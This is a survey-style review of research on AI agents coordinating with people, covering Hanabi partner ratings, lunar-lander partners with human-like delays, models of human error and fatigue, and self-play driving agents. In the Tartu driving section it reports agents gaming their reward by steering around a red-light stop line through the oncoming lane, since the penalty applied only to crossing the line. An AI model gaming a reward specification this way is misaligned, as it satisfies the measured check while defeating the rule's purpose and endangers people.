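A high score doesn't guarantee that people like playing with an agent. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) noted that people still regarded rule-based Hanabi agents as better teammates, even though learned agents outperformed them. In a comparison published the same year, people clearly preferred SmartBot, a rule-based agent that uses common human conventions, to an agent trained with Other-Play, although their scores with the two did not differ significantly.

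Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) followed this up at MIT Lincoln Laboratory in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, which examined whether tests among AI agents could predict what people would think of those agents. Each of the 241 participants played four games with one unidentified agent and four with another, and the researchers excluded the first game with each. Participants then rated each partner on teamwork, trust, predictability and similar qualities, and the researchers combined these ratings into a teamwork score of up to 35 points.

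The study used eight agents, one of which chose its moves at random. Across all eight, an agent's average score with unrelated AI partners correlated moderately with its teamwork rating (r = .370). Without the random agent, the correlation almost disappeared (r = .047, p = .344). The random agent scored very low with everyone and people disliked it, so it could create a correlation by itself. Among the other seven, the Other-Play agent and another learned agent scored highest with unrelated AI partners, at 16.4 and 16.1 points, yet people rated both low. Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings, so people do not object to learned partners as such.

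Even the score that people reached with an agent only weakly predicted their rating of it (r = .203). Scores between agents trained by the same method predicted ratings about equally well (r = .234). These correlations use individual ratings, which vary widely between people even for the same agent, so none could come close to 1. The study is good evidence against assuming that cross-play predicts human preference, but it tested only seven agents, and a different set might have produced a stronger correlation.

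Moves that look irrational seem particularly harmful to an agent's ratings. Agents that more often discarded a card that was certain to be playable, given the information they had, received lower ratings (r = −.200). Siu and colleagues estimate that the teamwork rating is 9 points lower for each additional percentage point of such discards. This estimate is an extrapolation, because the seven agents' rates ranged only from about 0% to 0.5%. The two agents with the highest rates were also the two rule-based ones, so another feature they share might explain part of the relationship.

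Participants could also press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. In 43% of the card plays they flagged, the agent had enough information to tell that the card was unplayable. People may react to such plays when they see them, but the agents' rates of these plays in AI-only games did not predict their teamwork ratings (r = .058, p = .242).

### Measuring the quality of a partner

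Siu and colleagues adapted most of their rating statements from an earlier questionnaire on working with robots. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) introduces two scales and tests them partly with Hanabi. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about the partner, such as whether it made clear what it wanted to achieve. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine about the team as a whole, the partner's contribution and the person's own. People rate each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

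In the Hanabi study, 94 students played two games each with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. Their average ratings for perceived cooperativity were 4.1 for the human partner, 3.7 for the rule-based agent and 2.4 for the learned agent. The difference between the two agents was large, while the difference between the human and the rule-based agent was small (p = .021). Ratings for teaming perception did not differ significantly between the human and the rule-based agent.

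The low rating for the learned agent is weak evidence about learned agents in general. It had trained with only one partner, the rule-based agent, and agents trained with a single partner usually do badly with anyone else. Before they filled in the questionnaire, participants also found out whether their partner had been a person or an AI agent. This may have affected the comparison with the human partner, but it cannot easily explain the large difference between the two agents' ratings.

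People rated their own contributions almost the same with all three partners, at 4.5 to 4.7. Attig and colleagues suggest that people tend to see themselves as cooperative whoever they play with. Including these self-ratings makes the partners look more alike, so researchers comparing partners should look at the answers about the partner and the team separately from the self-ratings.

The researchers dropped one statement from the cooperativity scale, about whether the partner realised that the two had different approaches to the goal. It fitted poorly with the other statements, and people were unsure how to answer it. But noticing a difference in approach is part of adapting to someone, so a study of adaptation would need to measure it in some other way. The scales can supplement task scores by recording how cooperative a partner seemed, but they have no established link to those scores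 yet.

### What a good proxy score says about people

A high score in the challenge shows that an agent can work with a skilled partner who follows the H-Group conventions fairly consistently. Such an agent would probably do better in a first game with hanab.live regulars than one that scores poorly. It is much less certain how large the advantage would be, or whether it would extend to beginners or people who use other conventions. The proxy score also can't show whether the pair would improve over ten games, because only one side could learn from them.

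Proxy scores may still be a better guide to human opinion than cross-play with unrelated AI agents. Off-belief learning and Other-Play were tested in both the challenge and the study by Siu and colleagues. With the proxies, off-belief learning scored 21.0 and Other-Play scored 13.9, and people also rated off-belief learning more highly. In cross-play with unrelated agents, off-belief learning scored lower, at 13.5 to Other-Play's 16.4. This is only one pair of methods, and the two studies used different versions of Other-Play.

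A direct test would have the same people play several games in a row with a range of agents whose proxy scores are known, and with the proxies themselves. If the agents ranked in the same order with people as with the proxies, developers could use the proxies with more confidence to choose between agents. The study would need beginners as well as H-Group players, since in the piKL3 experiment the best partner for an expert was the worst one for a beginner.

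## Reaction time, inconsistency and fatigue in a shared lunar lander

Hanabi players can take their time over a move, but in a real-time task the right move can be wrong if it comes a fifth of a second late. Most synthetic partners react instantly and see everything exactly. For *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, released in October 2026, Ash Simmons and two colleagues at the University of Exeter built partners with slower reactions and less precise vision, based on measurements of people.

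### How the partners are limited

The task is a version of Lunar Lander, a game in which a small craft must land gently between two flags. The agent can only switch the main engine on and off, and its partner can only fire the left or right side thruster. Neither can land the craft alone, so unlike in some Overcooked kitchens, an agent can't score well by ignoring its partner. The pair earns points for approaching the pad slowly and upright and loses points for using fuel. Landing adds up to 100 points, and crashing subtracts 100.

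Each partner has three delays. Its picture of the game is out of date by an average of 80 to 110 ms, which represents thinking time. Its commands take another 60 to 80 ms to reach the thruster, and after acting it needs 120 to 150 ms to recover before it can start a new action. The researchers drew a different set of averages for each partner. Every key press also lasts at least 80 ms, because people can't tap a key much faster.

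The delays vary from press to press. Each one is the sum of two random numbers,

$$\text{delay} = \mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2) + \text{Exp}(\tau),$$

where the second part has an average of $\tau$ and is occasionally much longer. It stands for brief distractions. With $\tau$ at 30 ms for thinking and recovery, they are very brief. The chance that this part exceeds 100 ms is about 4%, and the chance that it exceeds half a second is about 1 in 17 million. The partners therefore have uneven reactions but practically never lose track of the game, as a person does who glances away.

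The limits on eyesight follow Weber's law, a finding from perception research that people notice a change only if it is a large enough fraction of what they are already seeing. The partner keeps using the last speed it registered, $q$, until the true speed has changed by at least

$$\max(0.02,\; w\,|q|),$$

where $w$ is between 0.07 and 0.11, depending on the partner. If $w$ is 0.10 and the last registered speed was 0.50, the partner notices nothing until the speed reaches 0.45 or 0.55. Slow changes add up, so the partner eventually notices them too. For tilt, the threshold is roughly 2.6 to 4.6 degrees, but the researchers halved it when the craft was within 10 degrees of upright and quartered it within 2 degrees, because people judge angles best near the vertical.

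The partners first learned to fly the whole craft alone under these limits. The researchers then froze 45 of them and trained the agent with one chosen at random in each episode.

### Comparison with 20 people

To check whether the limits made the partners more human, Simmons and colleagues had 20 people from their department and its circle, all new to the game, play ten landings alone. They compared them with 45 limited partners and 45 unlimited agents on 22 features of play, such as how long each press lasted and how fast the craft was moving at the end. They summarised the differences in a single number, the energy distance:

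$$D = 2\,d_{\text{between}} - d_{\text{people}} - d_{\text{agents}}.$$

Here $d_{\text{between}}$ is the average difference between a person and an agent, $d_{\text{people}}$ that between two people, and $d_{\text{agents}}$ that between two agents.

Suppose the only feature is how long players hold a button. Half the people hold it for 200 ms and half for 400 ms, while every agent holds it for 300 ms. A person and an agent always differ by 100 ms, so the first term, twice that difference, is 200. Two people drawn at random differ by 100 ms on average, and the agents don't differ at all, so the distance is 200 − 100 − 0 = 100. The two groups have the same average, but the distance is above 0 because the agents don't vary as the people do. If the agents were also split evenly between 200 ms and 400 ms, it would be 0.

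The limited partners were at a distance of 4.12 from people, and the unlimited agents were at 7.41. For comparison, the researchers repeatedly split the 20 people into two random halves, which were 1.19 apart on average and between 0.57 and 3.03 apart in 95% of the splits. The limits therefore brought the partners closer to people, but the partners were still recognisably different. The limited partners were closer than the unlimited agents in 99.9% of resamples, so that order is fairly secure. The exact distances are much less certain because there were so few people.

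| Average per player | People | Limited partners | Unlimited agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Length of a side-thruster press | 299 ms | 280 ms | 47 ms |
| Length of a main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Time before correcting a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |
| Share of time using neither control | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Score | 77 | 109 | 286 |
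| Spread of scores between players (SD) | 211 | 50 | 8 |

The partners came closest to people in how long they pressed the side thrusters, but their main-engine presses were still more than a third too short. They did worse than unlimited agents on several other features. They spent too little time idle, and they corrected a tilt in less than half the time people took.

The tilt result is odd because 131 ms is shorter than the 140 to 190 ms that a partner needs on average to see something and act on it. The partners probably started many corrections before the craft passed the angle at which timing began. They could do this because the researchers had limited their view of the craft's tilt but not of how fast it was turning, a gap the paper acknowledges.

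The partners also varied too little. The standard deviation of how long they held the main engine was 49 ms, compared with 171 ms for people. People's scores varied even more, since some landed regularly and others hardly ever did. Part of this variation probably comes from skill rather than reaction speed. People had ten landings to learn the game, while each partner could train for up to 2.5 million steps, and slowing a trained partner's reactions does not make it a beginner. Adding partners from earlier in training, as fictitious co-play does, might supply some of the missing variation.

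### Equal scores in cross-play, and no results yet with people

Simmons and colleagues compared their agent with three others, one trained by fictitious co-play, one by population-based training, and one jointly with a single partner. They trained each type ten times and tested it with new partners made by each of the four methods, for a total of 96,000 episodes.

| Agent's training | New partners of its own kind | Partners of the other three kinds |
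|---|---:|---:|
| Limited partners | 203.4 | 266.6 |
| Population-based | 277.9 | 242.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | 280.1 | 232.6 |
| Joint training | 242.7 | 222.7 |

The new agent was the only one that did better with unfamiliar kinds of partner than with familiar ones, but the comparison favored it. The limited partners were the hardest for every agent to play with, and they were unfamiliar to every agent except the new one. Without them, the population-based agent's loss with unfamiliar partners shrinks from 35 points to about 10, and fictitious co-play's from 48 to about 22.

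A fairer comparison uses only partners that were unfamiliar to both agents. There, the new agent scored 4.5 points less than the population-based agent and 4.0 more than the fictitious co-play agent, and neither difference was statistically significant. It beat the jointly trained agent by 27.5 points. Training with slow, imprecise partners therefore did not clearly reduce performance with capable partners, but it gave no general advantage over the two stronger methods.

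With the limited partners, the new agent beat fictitious co-play by 21 points, which was barely significant, and its 10-point lead over the population-based agent was not significant. If people resemble the limited partners more than the others, the new agent's advantage with people could be about this large. But the same procedure produced both these partners and the ones the new agent trained with, so its lead may partly reflect familiarity.

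The researchers plan to test all four types with 100 people, each of whom will play 20 landings alone, 20 with each type, and then 20 more alone. No results had appeared by early December 2026. The study will also show whether the agents rank the same way with people as in cross-play, which poorly predicted people's opinions in Hanabi.

The closest existing test with human participants and continuous movement left out reaction time. In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies* (2026), bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues had 62 students herd virtual cattle with one of three agents. One followed a rule based on how people choose which animal to chase, another had trained with the first, and the third had trained by self-play. All three used the same model of human steering to move, so they differed only in their choices.

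The agent trained with the rule-following partner took more human-like paths than the self-play agent, but less human-like paths than the rule-following agent. The researchers measured resemblance to human pairs and not how quickly the teams finished, so the study doesn't show that training with the rule-following partner produced a better teammate. The students' own paths were nearly the same with all three agents.

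### Random errors and consistent habits

A delay that varies from press to press makes a partner inconsistent. People also make consistent errors, such as always taking the longer way round an obstacle. An agent can learn such a habit and plan around it, whereas it can do no more than allow for random errors.

The usual model of human error, Boltzmann rationality, covers only the first kind. It gives each possible course of action $x$ a probability

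$$P(x) \propto e^{\beta R(x)},$$

where $R(x)$ is the total reward and $\beta$ is how reliably the person picks good options. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. Boltzmann rationality still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as a fresh draw.

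Their alternative applies the same formula to whole policies:

$$P(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)},$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected score of policy $\pi$. The person in effect draws a policy once and keeps it, so each observed action makes some policies more likely and others less. After four days on route A, the model expects route A again.

Suppose an agent plays ten landings with the same partner, who steers in from either the left or the right each time. On each landing, the agent can prepare for one side, which earns 1 point if it guesses correctly and 0 otherwise, or play safe for 0.7 points. In one pool, every partner chooses a side at random each time. In the other, half the partners always come from the left and half always from the right. Partners in both pools come from the left 50% of the time on average. The table shows the expected points over ten landings.

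| Agent | Random partners | Consistent partners |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always plays safe | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Plays safe once, then prepares for the side the partner last used | 5.2 | 9.7 |

An agent trained only with random partners would learn to play safe and lose 2.7 points with each consistent partner, while an agent trained only with consistent partners would lose 1.8 points with each random partner. Real people fall in between. Copying the side a person chose last beats playing safe only if the person keeps to their usual side more than about 82% of the time. An agent that counted how often the person chose each side over many landings could do better than playing safe once that figure passed 70%.

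Each Exeter partner keeps the same average delays and eyesight, but the partners hardly favour one side thruster over the other. They scored 0.10 on the paper's measure of left-right imbalance, compared with 0.34 for people.

Laidlaw and Dragan built their distribution by training a network that turns a list of 1,000 random numbers into a policy, rewarding it for policies that score well and differ from each other. This takes no human data, but the designer has to know what the person is trying to achieve. They tested how well several models predicted people's next actions in the 2019 Overcooked recordings. Boltzmann rationality did no better than chance in three kitchens, while their distribution did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate human games.

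That comparison overstates how well some models predict people, because people stood still on most timesteps. Even a model that had no information about the game's reward did well, mainly by predicting that people would stand still. When the researchers left out those timesteps, Boltzmann rationality improved, but the new model and the clone still did better.

Laidlaw and Dragan also trained agents with partners drawn from each model and tested them with a human proxy, though not with people. The agents trained with consistent partners did better than those trained with Boltzmann-rational ones. Giving the agents a memory of the partner's earlier actions made little difference, although an agent needs memory to learn a partner's habits. The researchers suggest that agents with memory may be harder to train.

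The proxy may also have hidden the benefit, because it was a single clone of many people and its only input was the current state of the game. If half of those people always went left and half always went right, such a clone would go left half the time, like the random partners in the example. A single clone of a group can therefore turn consistent differences between people into noise, which leaves an agent with few habits to learn.

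*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes a smaller change to the usual model by letting $\beta$ depend on the situation, which allows for people who make more mistakes in difficult moments. The model leaves out fatigue, which would make a person's reliability also depend on how long they had been playing.

### Fatigue

No study seems to measure how people's play with a cooperative agent declines over a session. Most experiments are too short to expect much decline. The median participant in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* finished in 34 minutes, including instructions and questionnaires, and the CooT study by Wang and colleagues took around 30 minutes. The planned lander study has about 20 minutes of play, and people can take breaks whenever they want. Randomising the order of the agents also means that the average scores don't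 show the effects of tiredness or learning.

Research on people working with robots gives some reason to expect fatigue to have an effect. *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration*, a systematic review, found studies in which fatigue grew with time on the task and reduced the performance of the whole system. In *Understanding and Modeling Perceived Cognitive and Physical Strain Dynamics*, Wang, Xiao and Mueller (2026) had 16 people build wooden wall panels for an hour with a robot arm and an hour without it, with a half-hour rest after each. Their reported mental effort rose roughly steadily during work, then fell during rest, quickly at first and then more slowly. But participants also counted down in sevens as they built, and the robot repeated preset movements, so the task was very different from playing with an agent that responds. The study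 also measured how hard the work felt rather than how well people did it.

Online team games are closer to cooperative play, though the teammates are people, and the results conflict. *Individual performance in team-based online games* found that League of Legends players' performance fell by 8–10% on average between the start and end of a session. *Performance Dynamics and Success in Online Games* (2018) found that in a similar game, players' kills, assists and deaths rose by almost 10% in total, mostly in the last match. Because players choose when to stop, they will seem to get worse over a session if they quit after a bad match, or to warm up if they quit after a good one. *The Effects of Energy Drink Consumption on Cognitive and Physical Performance*, a laboratory study that fixed the number of matches at three, found no build-up of mental fatigue in elite players.

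Researchers have also studied fatigue in people who supervise an automatic system and take over when it fails. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, fatigue did not affect how well people took over from a highly automated system, although an earlier study had found an effect. Waiting for a fault is a different task from adjusting to a partner several times a second, so we can infer little about cooperative play from these results.

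None of the partner pools described so far includes partners that tire. The half-trained partners in fictitious co-play are less skilled from the start and stay that way. They are also a poor model of a tired expert, who still knows what to do but acts late or misses a cue.

Simulated fatigue does exist in research on dividing up work. *A Learning Based Optimal Human Robot Collaboration with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2017) treats a worker's fatigue as a state that changes with the tasks the worker and robot do. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a program to decide whether a person or an AI should classify each image in a series. Their simulated experts warm up briefly, then decline. After the warm-up, an expert who has classified $n$ images is correct with probability

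$$w(n) = w_{\text{base}} + \frac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{k(n-m)}},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the decline and $k$ is its steepness. With one of the paper's example settings and a series of 100 images, the expert peaks at about 95% after two or three images, falls to about 73% after 50 and ends near 50%. The program trained on many such curves, learned to save the expert for the images where they would help most, and was more accurate than methods that assumed constant performance.

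Zhang and colleagues tested the program with experts simulated by the same formula, so they showed that planning for fatigue helps if people tire in roughly this way, but not that people do. The program also only decides who does each task, whereas in the lander a tired partner's late thrust changes what the agent should do with the engine at that moment.

A designer could easily adapt the Exeter partners by lengthening their delays and adding real lapses of attention as a session went on. It is harder to know how quickly people change when they play with an agent, but rest breaks could help researchers find out. If people play worse late in a long session and recover after a break, the decline was probably due to fatigue. They should still retain most of what they have learned about the game or the agent after the break.

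## Self-play drivers and people in traffic

In the games described so far, both players received the same score. Drivers each want to get somewhere different without losing time, but nobody gains from a crash, and they often need one another's help. A driver joining a motorway needs someone to leave a gap, and when two cars reach an unmarked junction together, one has to let the other go first. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats driving as a mixed-motive game, in which players pursue their own objectives but also have to coordinate.

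Priority rules determine which car should go first at a junction, but self-play agents can settle on any convention that avoids crashes. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, note that these agents have no built-in reason to prefer one side of the road to the other. They may also drive closer together than human reaction times allow, because a copy of the same agent drives every car around them. Most of self-play's successes came from competitive games, as *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes.

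### Gigaflow's three million kilometres

The largest test of self-play driving is reported in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, by Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025). They built a simulator called Gigaflow and used it to train a single neural network that controls all the moving traffic, including lorries, cyclists and pedestrians.

Each road user earned reward for reaching a series of points on a map and for keeping to its lane, and lost reward for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration. The researchers varied the weights of these rewards and penalties between road users. The network received the weights of the road user it controlled but not those of the others, so it had to cope with neighbours who ran red lights or, in rare cases, drove against the traffic. These hidden differences resemble the private rewards in hidden-utility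 self-play.

Up to 150 road users shared each simulated world, on altered versions of eight synthetic maps. In under ten days of training, they covered 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving. The network has no memory, so it can react to a car that is braking now but can't learn that a particular driver tends to brake late.

After training, an agent averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents in a test where all the traffic consisted of self-play agents running the same network. The researchers also set every agent to put safety first, reduced the random disturbances in how vehicles moved, and let the agents update their controls more often than in training.

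For comparison, the researchers cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of San Francisco. Those drivers shared the road with other people, and not every crash is reported to the police, so the figures don't show that the agent is a safer driver.

The agent also outscored specialised systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. The paper describes the recorded scenes in two of them as driving among humans, but the other cars in those scenes followed versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed from its distance to the car ahead. In one of the two, the formula controlled cars travelling along paths that human drivers had taken.

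In that benchmark, the agent had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five. They blamed more than half of the collisions on the formula-driven cars, which sometimes swerved straight into the agent. These results are strong cross-play evidence, because the agent coped with several kinds of artificial traffic it hadn't trained with. They do not show how people would respond to the agent, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say their work was entirely in simulation.

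The varied rewards were probably important to that result. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports on agents trained by self-play for 100 billion steps and tested with self-play traffic and with traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. More training alone did not close the gap between the two test results. The paper recommends Gigaflow's varied reward weights as a remedy.

### Which traffic rules emerged in Tartu

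In August 2026, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen of the University of Tartu in Estonia published *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, a closer look at how self-play agents drive. They followed Gigaflow's approach on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes, and they hope eventually to use the result in a real car there.

Their rewards were similar to Gigaflow's but did not penalise agents for crossing a stop line. Most stop lines in Tartu are at yield signs, where a driver needs to stop only if someone else is coming. The researchers set up test scenes on the map and judged the agent's behaviour by hand to see which rules had emerged anyway.

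| Situation | Scenes | What the agent did |
|---|---:|---|
| Starts in the wrong lane for a turn | 128 | Changed lanes before turning in all but one |
| Main road meets a side road with a stop line | 63 | No collisions, but the main-road car gave way in 59% |
| Pedestrian waits at a crossing | 64 | Stopped in 39% |
| Pedestrian walks over the crossing | 64 | Stopped in 14%, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and in front in 15% |

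The agent reliably turned from the correct lane, but it changed lanes only one to three seconds before left turns, which would give a person driving behind little warning. Before right turns, it changed lanes almost immediately about 90% of the time.

The junction result is the clearest example of a private convention. Both cars were self-play agents, and they never collided, but the car with priority gave way more often than not. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the agents, the order changed in only one of the 63 scenes, so the agents were apparently using something else to decide who went first, perhaps speed and position. A person on the main road would expect the car on the side road to wait and might not slow down for it. The study did not test the agents with people, so we don't know how often this would cause a crash.

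There are also no figures for human drivers at the same crossings, and human drivers don't always stop for pedestrians. Still, driving in front of someone already walking across is a serious departure from the rules, even if it happened in only 15% of scenes.

The agents also drove in CARLA, a simulator with its own rule-following traffic. The researchers reviewed 117 cases in which their agents broke the rule at a stop sign. In 62% of them, there was nobody to give way to. In 24%, the agents stopped for another car but in the wrong place, and in 14% they failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. Sometimes an agent pulled out to pass a slower car and met an oncoming one, and both braked and stayed where they were. Sisask and colleagues say one likely reason their agents did worse than Gigaflow's is that the agents relied too heavily on other drivers' cooperation.

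Other failures came from the reward and had little to do with the training partners. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed, the agent drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane, because the penalty applied only to crossing the line. Most of the other violations came from a mismatch between the training rules and CARLA's rules.

The training records also show that a careful driver can only partly make up for a careless one. Each driver had a random weight between 0 and 1 for avoiding collisions. At least one driver had a weight below 0.1 in 49% of collisions, compared with the roughly 19% expected if collisions were unrelated to the weights. The other driver's weight made little difference.

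Some of these failures might disappear with more training. The Tartu networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and scored 30 or less out of 100 on CARLA's test routes, where Gigaflow scored 93. But more practice with copies of itself would not by itself teach an agent to give way at a yield sign, because the cars avoid a crash equally well if the other one waits. Sisask and colleagues suggest more specific rewards for some rules. For rules like yielding, where they have not found a general way to define proper behavior, they suggest using human data.

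### Adding human driving to self-play

In 2024, Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained driving agents by self-play with a small penalty for moving away from a clone of recorded drivers. The same kind of penalty later kept the Hanabi proxies close to human play. The clone learned from 30 minutes of driving across 200 scenes in a dataset released by the robotaxi company Waymo. The agents were rewarded only for reaching their destination, so anything else they learned about driving like a person had to come from the penalty.

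The researchers then tested the agents in 10,000 new scenes, once with copies of themselves and once with replayed traffic, in which every other car repeats its recorded movements. The table gives the percentage of cars that reached their destination and the percentage that collided.

| Training | Arrived: with copies | Arrived: replayed traffic | Collided: with copies | Collided: replayed traffic |
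|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-play | 85.7 | 67.4 | 8.9 | 27.3 |
| Self-play with the human penalty | 86.7 | 76.3 | 6.4 | 14.7 |
| Training in replayed traffic with the penalty | 76.5 | 72.7 | 10.3 | 11.4 |
| Clone alone | 49.2 | 44.0 | 14.1 | 14.4 |

The plain self-play agents and the human-regularised agents did about equally well when driving with copies of themselves. In replayed recordings of human traffic, arrival rates fell by 18 percentage points for the plain self-play agents and by 10 for the human-regularised agents. If we treat the recordings as partners, plain self-play therefore had a regret of at least 9 points. The researchers watched 50 scenes and found that the human-regularised agents kept more distance from other cars and drove more like the people in the recordings.

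Agents that had trained directly in replayed traffic collided even less there, but they left the road more often and reached fewer destinations.

Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, replaced the small clone with a much stronger model of human driving. This reference model sees the whole scene and gives a probability for each of 200 short movements that a car could make next. The agent sees only its own surroundings, but during training it earns extra reward for movements that the reference model considers likely. It also pays a penalty for differing from the model's probabilities:

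$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{agent} \,\|\, \text{reference}) = \sum_a p_{\text{agent}}(a)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{agent}}(a)}{p_{\text{reference}}(a)}.$$

The 2024 penalty had the two sets of probabilities in the opposite order, which changes the result. Suppose people pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, while the agent goes left 99% of the time. The 2024 penalty would be 1.61 and SPACeR's 0.64. If people instead go left 99% of the time and the agent half the time, the two values swap. SPACeR's version therefore penalizes an agent less for settling on one common human habit and more for making movements that people rarely make.

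The penalty accounted for most of the improvement in realism. In a separate comparison, adding only the penalty to ordinary self-play improved realism, while adding only the reward for likely movements did not. The agent also didn't need an especially good reference model. With the weakest one, which scored 0.64 for realism, the agent still scored 0.73.

### Thirty minutes of driving, with far more self-play

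In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much recorded human driving such a penalty needs. They trained clones on 10 minutes to 30 hours of recordings and used each to regularise agents over 20 billion steps of self-play, equal to about 63 years of driving. They compared these agents with plain self-play and with an imitation model trained mainly to predict recorded movements. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 new scenes with replayed traffic in which an agent collided or left the road. An at-fault collision is one the agent caused.

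| Training | Recorded driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-play | None | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5 | 17.9 | 16.8 |
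| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.1 |

Thirty minutes of recordings cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and the agents caused fewer such collisions than an imitation model with 52 days of data. More recordings made little further difference. But the penalty also made the agents leave the road about twice as often as plain self-play agents.

Collisions were also less severe with regularisation. In one comparison, a plain self-play agent caused 213 collisions and a regularised agent caused 62. About 50 of the plain agent's collisions changed a car's speed by more than 15 mph, the level above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, compared with only one of the regularised agent's.

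Plain self-play agents also hurried, because their training rewarded them for arriving early. They finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 for the regularised agents. The plain agents followed roughly the same routes as people but reached each point at different times. The regularised agents left longer gaps and yielded more readily.

In the 200 hardest scenes, the regularised agents' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Some of those collisions were almost impossible to avoid because a replayed car cut in abruptly.

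Human data can't explain most of the progress since 2024. The collision rate of plain self-play agents in replayed traffic fell from 27.3% in the first study to 2.7% in the second. Agents in the first study trained for only 140 million steps of self-play because the simulator was slow. The two tests also differed, for example in which car the agent controlled, but much of the improvement probably came from more training and better simulation.

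It is also uncertain whether the recordings show only human driving. Both studies took their demonstrations only from the car that carried the recording equipment, because its position is the most accurate. Cornelisse and colleagues call this human driving, but *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) lists the recording cars in Waymo's dataset as driving autonomously. If this is right, the agents learned partly from Waymo's software. That may still have helped, since Waymo's cars have to drive among people, but the effect would not come purely from imitating people.

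Some researchers don't want a human anchor. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that the penalty ties agents to what people happened to do in the recordings and stops self-play from exploring beyond it. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together without recordings, and gives each type its own rewards and ways of moving. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues, 2026) trained agents only on artificial motorway scenes, with rewards for suitable speeds and timely lane changes. In 512 recorded motorway scenes, these agents succeeded 96.3% of the time and came much closer to the recorded paths than earlier self-play agents did. Motorways may suit this approach because much of what people do there is easy to write into a reward. The Tartu researchers found that giving way at a junction is harder.

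### What Waymo's realism score measures

Researchers often compare simulated drivers using the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge benchmark. A simulator receives the first second of a recorded scene and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The benchmark measures how well these versions match what really happened in how road users move, interact, and use the road. For each feature, such as speed, it estimates how likely the recorded value was, given the simulated ones. It then combines the results into a single score, where higher means more realistic.

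Suppose a recorded driver slowed to 20 km/h before a junction. If many of the simulated versions also slow to about 20 km/h, the recorded speed counts as likely and the simulator scores well. If all of them drive through at 50 km/h, the simulator scores badly, even if nobody crashes.

| Training | Realism in the SPACeR study | Realism in the June 2026 study |
|---|---:|---:|
| Self-play | 0.710 | 0.680 |
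| Self-play with a penalty based on a clone | 0.716 | 0.725 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | – |
| Best imitation model | 0.766 | 0.755 |

Human data raised realism in both studies, and in the June 2026 study, 30 minutes of recordings produced the full gain. But scores from different studies are hard to compare. Gigaflow's agent, for example, also trained by self-play alone, yet it scored 0.62.

The imitation model scored highest for realism in the June 2026 study but caused more than twice as many collisions as the regularised agents. Chang and colleagues also found cases where the benchmark penalised reasonable driving. In one, the SPACeR agent got a low score for its use of the road because it carried straight on, staying on the road, while the recorded driver turned into a car park. The benchmark can also reward a simulated car for hitting something if faulty sensor data make the recorded car appear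 to have done so.

### Why replayed traffic can't respond

All the collision rates above with "human" traffic come from replays, and a replayed car can't respond to the new agent. Suppose the original driver went through a junction without stopping and a second car followed. If the agent stops there, the replayed car behind will drive into it, although a person would have braked. This is why the 2026 study counted at-fault collisions separately.

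Replays can also make an agent look better than it is. Suppose a cautious agent leaves a long gap before a merge. A real driver in the next lane might move into it, forcing the agent to brake. The replayed driver stays in their lane because that is what they did behind the original car. The test therefore doesn't show that people might take advantage of the agent's caution.

Training with replays has a similar weakness, because agents learn to drive among cars that never react to them. In the June 2026 study, agents that trained directly in replayed traffic caused at-fault collisions in 0.2–0.3% of replayed scenes, but 0.8–1.2% of scenes with copies of themselves.

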